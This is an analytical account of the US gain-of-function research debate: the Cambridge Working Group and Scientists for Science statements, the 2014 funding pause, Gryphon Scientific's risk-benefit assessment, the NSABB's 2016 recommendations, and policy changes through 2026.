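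Lipsitch wanted more and better surveillance but warned the board against calling it predictive. Officials paid most attention to animal strains that had already infected a few people, but nobody had detected any of the four most recent pandemic viruses in people before the pandemics began. Perez defended the research but conceded that it answered specific questions and did not predict anything.

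In April 2015 Lipsitch sent the board *Improving pandemic influenza risk assessment* (2014), which he had written with many co-authors, including Sander Herfst of Erasmus, who was first author on Fouchier's disputed H5N1 paper. They agreed that nobody could yet predict which animal influenza virus would cause the next pandemic, and noted that large parts of the world had little or no surveillance.

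Schultz-Cherry claimed only that the research helps to rank strains, and none of this refutes that. But officials can rank only the viruses that someone has found, so the value of the experiments depends heavily on the amount of surveillance. Adam, Magee and colleagues argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017) that the expected benefits had still not materialized.

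### "Remarkably similar"

Casadevall and Imperiale (2014) published the editorial *Risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments with pathogens of pandemic potential* four days after the Scientists for Science statement. They wrote that the two groups' statements shared "many points of agreement," and in 2015 they called the groups' positions "remarkably similar." The table compares the two statements.

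| Issue | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Creating potential pandemic pathogens | Research on dangerous pathogens in general |
| Laboratory safety | Even the most secure laboratories are fallible | Laboratories can do the research safely |
| Limits on experiments | Curtail these experiments until an assessment is complete | Rely on safe laboratories instead |
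| Assessment | Quantitative, covering risks, benefits and safer methods | Specific to each experiment and laboratory; benefits are hard to assess |
| Asilomar | A possible model | A poor comparison, because regulation is now extensive |
| Next step | A modern version of Asilomar | A meeting organized by a neutral body |

Both groups wanted to protect public health and reduce the risk of accidents, and both were willing to have experts assess the risks and discuss the results. They disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. The Cambridge group wanted to pause a whole class of experiments until an assessment was complete, while Scientists for Science wanted them to continue under the existing rules. For virologists with grants, this was the most important question. The groups were therefore "remarkably similar" in what they wanted to discuss, but much less so in the policies they supported.

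The difference in subject helps explain how someone could sign both statements. A scientist could believe that research on dangerous pathogens is generally safe and essential, and also that a few experiments should wait. Lipkin told the board that he signed both because neither was ideal and he saw merits in each. He considered gain-of-function research essential but proposed two conditions, which he called "Lipkin's Laws." Researchers should not pursue high-threat experiments unless vaccines or drugs against the disease were available, and they should not risk making existing vaccines or drugs useless without a backup plan. Because these conditions would limit the types of experiment scientists could do, he was closer to the Cambridge group on this point.

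Imperiale had also signed both groups' statements. He and Casadevall described the groups as heterogeneous, and their own opposition to a moratorium was an example. In their November 2014 comment to the board, they worried more about interrupting existing projects than about delaying new ones. They feared that people would leave the field and that talented newcomers might avoid it because work had already stopped at least three times. A pause meant to prevent a laboratory accident could then leave people more vulnerable to a natural pandemic.

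They also thought the government should have discussed the work before stopping it. They wrote that the discussion at Asilomar had come before the moratorium. In fact, scientists called for a voluntary moratorium in July 1974 and met at Asilomar in February 1975. That sequence is closer to what the Cambridge statement proposed.

Other members of the Cambridge group wanted firmer limits. In a letter in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014), Charles Stack, a charter member, supported suspending the funding until an open forum could discuss the issues. Inglesby, a founder of the group, told the board that there might be some experiments to create new, virulent, human-transmissible strains that nobody should do. Casadevall, also a founder, was closer to Scientists for Science on this question and disagreed, because even those experiments might teach researchers something tremendously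 important. In May 2015 Hale, another founder, gave the board a list of twelve possible "red lines," including making highly pathogenic bird influenza transmissible between people.

The disagreement later narrowed. In 2023 the American Academy of Microbiology held a workshop for scientists with varied opinions. Casadevall and Imperiale helped report on it. According to the American Society for Microbiology, none of the participants proposed a blanket halt, but they acknowledged that researchers should not perform certain experiments. They did not settle which of the remaining experiments were justified.

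### What predicted a scientist's choice

In *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (2017), the sociologists Edelmann, Moody and Light looked for patterns in who had signed which statement. They matched 378 signatories with 19,257 papers they had published, and used the author lists to work out who had collaborated before the dispute. They also identified eight research specialties using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

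They then tested how well a scientist's specialty and collaborators predicted which statement the scientist chose, allowing for other differences, including gender, country, number of publications and years since the last degree.

Specialists in virology, immunology and, to a lesser degree, cellular biochemistry were more likely to sign the Scientists for Science statement, even after accounting for their collaborators. Having collaborators who signed it also predicted support, but much of this effect disappeared after accounting for specialty, probably because virologists often work with other virologists.

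For the Cambridge group, collaborators predicted support better than specialty did. Scientists who had worked with its signatories were more likely to sign, whatever their field. Specialties such as public health and evolutionary genetics predicted support when analyzed alone, but had little effect once the analysis included collaborators.

Edelmann and colleagues suggested that supporters of Scientists for Science were drawing on their knowledge of laboratory precautions, while the Cambridge group had recruited through personal contacts. The data fit this explanation but cannot prove it, because they record each scientist's position only once. If two co-authors both signed the Cambridge statement, one may have persuaded the other, but they may also have chosen to work together years earlier because they had similar attitudes, or the same organizer may have asked both. Counting only earlier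 collaborations rules out the possibility that signing led to the collaboration, but not the other explanations. Edelmann and colleagues acknowledged that such data cannot fully identify the effect of peers. To measure it, researchers would need to know what the scientists thought before and after their colleagues took sides.

The effect of specialty is equally open to interpretation. Virologists may have supported the research because they understood the safeguards, or because they feared that restrictions would spread to their own work. The paper discounted financial interest because most signatories had no direct stake in gain-of-function research, but virologists who don't do these experiments could still worry about new rules for their field.

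A signature is also a crude measure of opinion. The authors treated the Cambridge statement as support for a continued moratorium, which misrepresents Casadevall and Imperiale. The authors also studied only people who had signed a statement, so their results may not apply to the many scientists who signed neither.

These patterns also cannot show which group was right. Virologists' experience may make them better judges of containment or too comfortable with its dangers. An epidemiologist who signed because a colleague asked could still be right about how far an escaped virus would spread.

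## What the advisory board decided and how far it followed either group

In May 2016 the board recommended an extra federal review for a small class of experiments, which was closer to the Cambridge group's position. It was closer to Scientists for Science in declining to list any experiments that scientists should never do.

### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the government would release no new money for studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them by the respiratory route. The pause did not cover tests of natural viruses unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The government also asked scientists to stop any such work already under way, whoever was paying for it.

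The Cambridge group had asked for something similar three months earlier, but Andrew Hebbeler of the White House office gave the board a different origin for the idea on 22 October. According to the NSABB minutes, he said it came up amid that summer's laboratory incidents. The discussion was mostly among federal agencies, whose leaders thought the incidents cast doubt on basic assumptions about safety. The minutes do not record him mentioning either group.

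The Cambridge statement opened with the same incidents, so the government could have reached a similar conclusion on its own. But connecting the incidents with gain-of-function research required a further step, which Lipsitch had taken publicly in June. The group may therefore have influenced which research the government paused, although no official said so.

Critics and defenders of the research both complained that the pause was interrupting surveillance of natural viruses. Schultz-Cherry feared that such work might stop around the world while researchers waited for answers from their funders. Inglesby called the slowdown an unintended consequence that the government could undo.

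According to the NSABB minutes, NIH had written to the affected researchers by 25 November to explain that the pause did not cover surveillance. That day the board voted 20 to 1 for a statement urging the government to clarify the scope of the pause and to grant exceptions faster. NIH sent the letters before this vote, so the complaints in October may have had more effect than the board's statement.

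### The assessment

The government asked the board to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits, and to recommend how to evaluate proposed studies. It expected the final recommendations by August 2015, but the board delivered them nine months later.

The National Academies held a public symposium in December 2014, where a common theme was that "gain of function" was too broad a term and that only some of the studies it covered were worrying. This led the board to try to identify those studies, according to the NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

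In May 2015 the NSABB unanimously approved its instructions for the assessment, the *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). The board wanted an independent contractor to examine the risks and benefits of doing the experiments and of not doing them, to analyze safer alternatives impartially, and to allow for human error. It also wanted to know how likely each benefit was and how long it would take.

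NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to analyze the risks and benefits of the research. Rocco Casagrande, who led the eight-month study, told the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) that it had three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. He and his colleagues had too little data to say how risky work with natural viruses was, so they mostly estimated relative risk, meaning how much worse an accident with a modified virus would be than the same accident with a natural one.

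The NSABB minutes for January 2016 give the main results:

- Natural bird influenza viruses and coronaviruses did not spread well enough among people to cause a global outbreak, so making them more transmissible could increase the risk significantly.
- A modified influenza virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people who fell ill would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain.
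- Breaches of security deserved as much attention as accidents.
- Gain-of-function studies were the only effective way at the time to develop adequate seasonal influenza vaccines, and they helped officials to judge which viruses might cause a pandemic.

The vaccine finding gave the disputed experiments only limited support. The board later excluded vaccine development from its definition of research of concern, so the clearest benefit came largely from work that few people wanted to restrict.

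Relative risks are also hard to interpret. Suppose work with one natural virus has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic each year, and work with another has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Increasing the smaller risk tenfold adds 9 in a million, while doubling the larger risk adds 1,000 in a million. The choice of natural virus for comparison matters for the same reason. Gryphon found that no modification greatly increased the risk from pandemic influenza, but its comparison was with the 1918 virus, which was already so dangerous that little could make it much worse.

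### Casadevall's prediction

The reactions to Gryphon's assessment in January 2016 supported Casadevall's prediction that no figure would settle the debate. Lipsitch said it understated the risks and exaggerated the benefits, and that even the risks it estimated were too high to justify the research. Inglesby objected to treating the risk of work with the 1918 virus as acceptable. Fouchier complained that Gryphon had ignored the extra safety measures in laboratories like his. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist, thought the assessment overstated some risks and understated the risk of not doing the research.

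But this was not a fair test, because Gryphon produced few figures that could have settled anything. The board had asked it to estimate how likely the benefits were, but it did not, and the working group found it hard to compare them with the risks. Casagrande himself called the estimates of absolute risk the weakest part of the study and said they should not be the basis for policy. He thought people would do better to decide what level of risk was acceptable. That is a stronger reason to believe Casadevall, because even a precise estimate would not determine what level is acceptable.

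The assessment did provide evidence on two narrower disputes. Casagrande had expected to confirm Lipsitch's view that most of the risk came from events outside containment areas. Instead, he found that reports often confused laboratory incidents with infections, which supports the objection to the Cambridge group's claim that incidents occurred "over twice a week."

Relman asked whether Gryphon had interviewed researchers who avoided gain-of-function work. Corey Meyer of Gryphon answered that everyone interviewed used both gain-of-function and alternative methods, and that few researchers who used only alternatives had responded to requests. This supports Lipsitch's complaint that the claims of unique benefits came from people already doing the research.

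### What the board recommended

On 24 May 2016 the board unanimously approved its recommendations, which the NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) sets out. They concern "gain-of-function research of concern," meaning research that one can reasonably expect to produce a pathogen with both of these attributes:

- It is likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people.
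- It is likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death in people.

An experiment can count as research of concern without enhancing both transmissibility and virulence. If a natural virus is already highly virulent in people, a study expected to make it highly transmissible as well counts. The H5N1 experiments that started the controversy fit this description. The working group expected surveillance, studies of the properties of circulating viruses, and vaccine development not to count as research of concern.

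The board wanted the government to fund research of concern only if it met all eight of these principles:

1. Peer reviewers consider the research scientifically worthwhile and likely to have a high impact on its field.
2. Scientific evidence indicates that the pathogen could arise naturally.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
4. No safer and equally effective method could answer the same scientific question.
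5. The researchers and their institution can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers expect to share the results broadly, within the law.
7. The funding arrangements allow for risk management and continuing oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Researchers would first identify such work in their own proposals, and the funding agency would check. A department-level panel, with experts in fields such as public health, security, law and ethics, would then apply the principles before the agency made its decision.

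The board thought this necessary because existing oversight was "not sufficient for all GOF research of concern." Many of the rules, like those on dual-use research, applied only to listed agents. The MERS virus was not a select agent, and the health department's special review applied to only two influenza viruses. Much privately funded research was not subject to federal oversight, so the board recommended that the government find ways to oversee it too.

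The board also found that some studies should not be done because their benefits do not justify their risks, "including possibly some GOF research of concern." The board's working group gave one hypothetical example, a virus so unlikely to arise in nature that studying it would apparently have no public health benefit. It did not draw up a list, because risks and benefits change as new diseases and treatments appear, and a reviewer needs the details of a proposal to judge it. Joseph McDade, a board member, had also warned that people would assume anything left out of prescriptive guidelines was acceptable.

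These are good reasons not to list particular experiments, but weaker reasons to have no general prohibition. The board did adopt a general prohibition in its second principle, which rules out funding for pathogens that are highly unlikely to arise naturally.

### Each group's demands and the outcome

| Demand | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Curtail the experiments until an assessment is complete | Cambridge Working Group | Largely met: a pause on new funding, but only a voluntary halt to work under way |
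| A quantitative, objective and credible assessment | Cambridge Working Group | Partly met: an independent study, but mostly of relative risks, with no figures for benefits |
| Safer approaches whenever possible | Cambridge Working Group | Partly met: required only if they answer the same scientific question |
| A modern Asilomar | Cambridge Working Group | Not met: the symposia were for discussion, not for writing rules |
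| A meeting organized by a neutral body | Scientists for Science | Met: two National Academies symposia |
| Rely on safe laboratories instead of limiting experiments | Scientists for Science | Mostly rejected: safe laboratories are necessary but not sufficient |
| Assess specific experiments in existing laboratories | Scientists for Science | Met for future proposals, but Gryphon assessed broad types of experiment |
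| A list of "red lines" | Hale, of the Cambridge group | Rejected in favor of general principles |

Scientists for Science lost the argument that existing oversight was enough, but its members could still apply for money to do almost any experiment. The Cambridge group won a pause and a stricter review. Lipsitch and Inglesby had expected an impartial assessment to conclude that the influenza experiments were unjustifiable, but the board found that research of concern could generally be funded if researchers and reviewers took proper care.

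### Influence or coincidence

The changes between drafts are the best evidence of either group's influence. In December 2015 the NSABB Working Group had a third criterion for research of concern, that the pathogen resist public health control measures. At the January meeting Relman asked the board to drop it, arguing that resistance was irrelevant if an experiment had made a pathogen more transmissible. Lipsitch thought the definition too narrow because vaccines and drugs would not be available widely enough to protect the world.

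By May resistance had gone from a separate requirement to one of several reasons for judging that a pathogen could spread uncontrollably. Another was that existing countermeasures "would be unavailable globally in sufficient quantities," which is almost exactly Lipsitch's point.

The working group attributed the revision to the second National Academies symposium, in March 2016, and did not name Lipsitch or Relman. Two board members, Marcelle Layton and Jeffrey Miller, had also asked for another look at the criteria. The two Cambridge founders therefore probably contributed to the change but were not its only source.

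Relman may also have inspired the principle about natural pathogens. When Susan Wolf, a board member, asked him in January which research nobody should do, he proposed ruling out attempts to create a highly transmissible, highly virulent agent that does not exist in nature. None of the seven principles in the draft then under discussion mentioned nature. The principle that the working group added by May is weaker than his proposal, because it allows researchers to create a virus that does not exist yet but could evolve naturally. Defenders of the H5N1 experiments said they were studying such viruses.

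He and Lipsitch had less effect on the finding about oversight, where their criticism changed the wording more than the conclusion. Both disputed the December draft's statement that the government had "effective policy frameworks in place," while Kawaoka defended it by describing the many reviews his own H5N1 proposal had gone through. The May version mentions only that the government has "several policies," but the December draft already included the finding that oversight was insufficient for some research of concern.

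A comment by Evans, a Cambridge founder, may have backfired. At the May meeting he pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether a safer alternative had to address the same question as the proposed experiment or only a similar one. The board chose "the same," which made the requirement easier for researchers to satisfy and moved it further from Lipsitch and Galvani's proposal to look for safer ways of getting the same public health benefit.

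The requirement is poor evidence of the group's influence. Before Lipsitch testified, the government had already told the board to consider safer methods, and the health department's 2013 rules for H5N1 research included a similar test.

The influence of Scientists for Science is harder to trace. Kawaoka argued in January for using existing rules and judging proposals individually, but the December draft already favored this. He and Duprex could have influenced the draft when they addressed the board in October 2014, but the 2013 rules, under which the health department reviewed individual proposals, also provided a model.

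The outcome was perhaps closest to the views of Lipkin and Imperiale, who had signed both statements. Like Lipkin before him, Imperiale told the board in January 2016 that federal oversight was necessary, but warned that too many barriers would drive good researchers away.

### US policy since 2016

Samuel Stanley, the board's chair, urged the government to replace the pause with the new review as quickly as possible. Doing so took another 19 months. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and that December the health department adopted a framework for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens." NIH lifted the pause the same day, about two years after Gryphon delivered its draft assessment.

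The 2017 framework kept the board's two attributes and most of its principles. It changed the principle that the pathogen must be able to arise naturally, so that reviewers instead had to decide whether it was a credible source of a future human pandemic. The framework applied only to research that the health department funded, so the gap in oversight of private research remained.

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that combined the rules for dual-use research and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The new policy came out in July 2026, about ten months late.

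The 2026 policy reverses two of the board's choices. The board wanted a special review for research of concern, whereas the government now refuses to fund research it considers dangerous. The board's definition also covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, but under the 2026 policy any one of seven outcomes can be enough. An experiment that made a virus more transmissible but not highly virulent would have fallen outside the board's definition and could now be ineligible for federal money.
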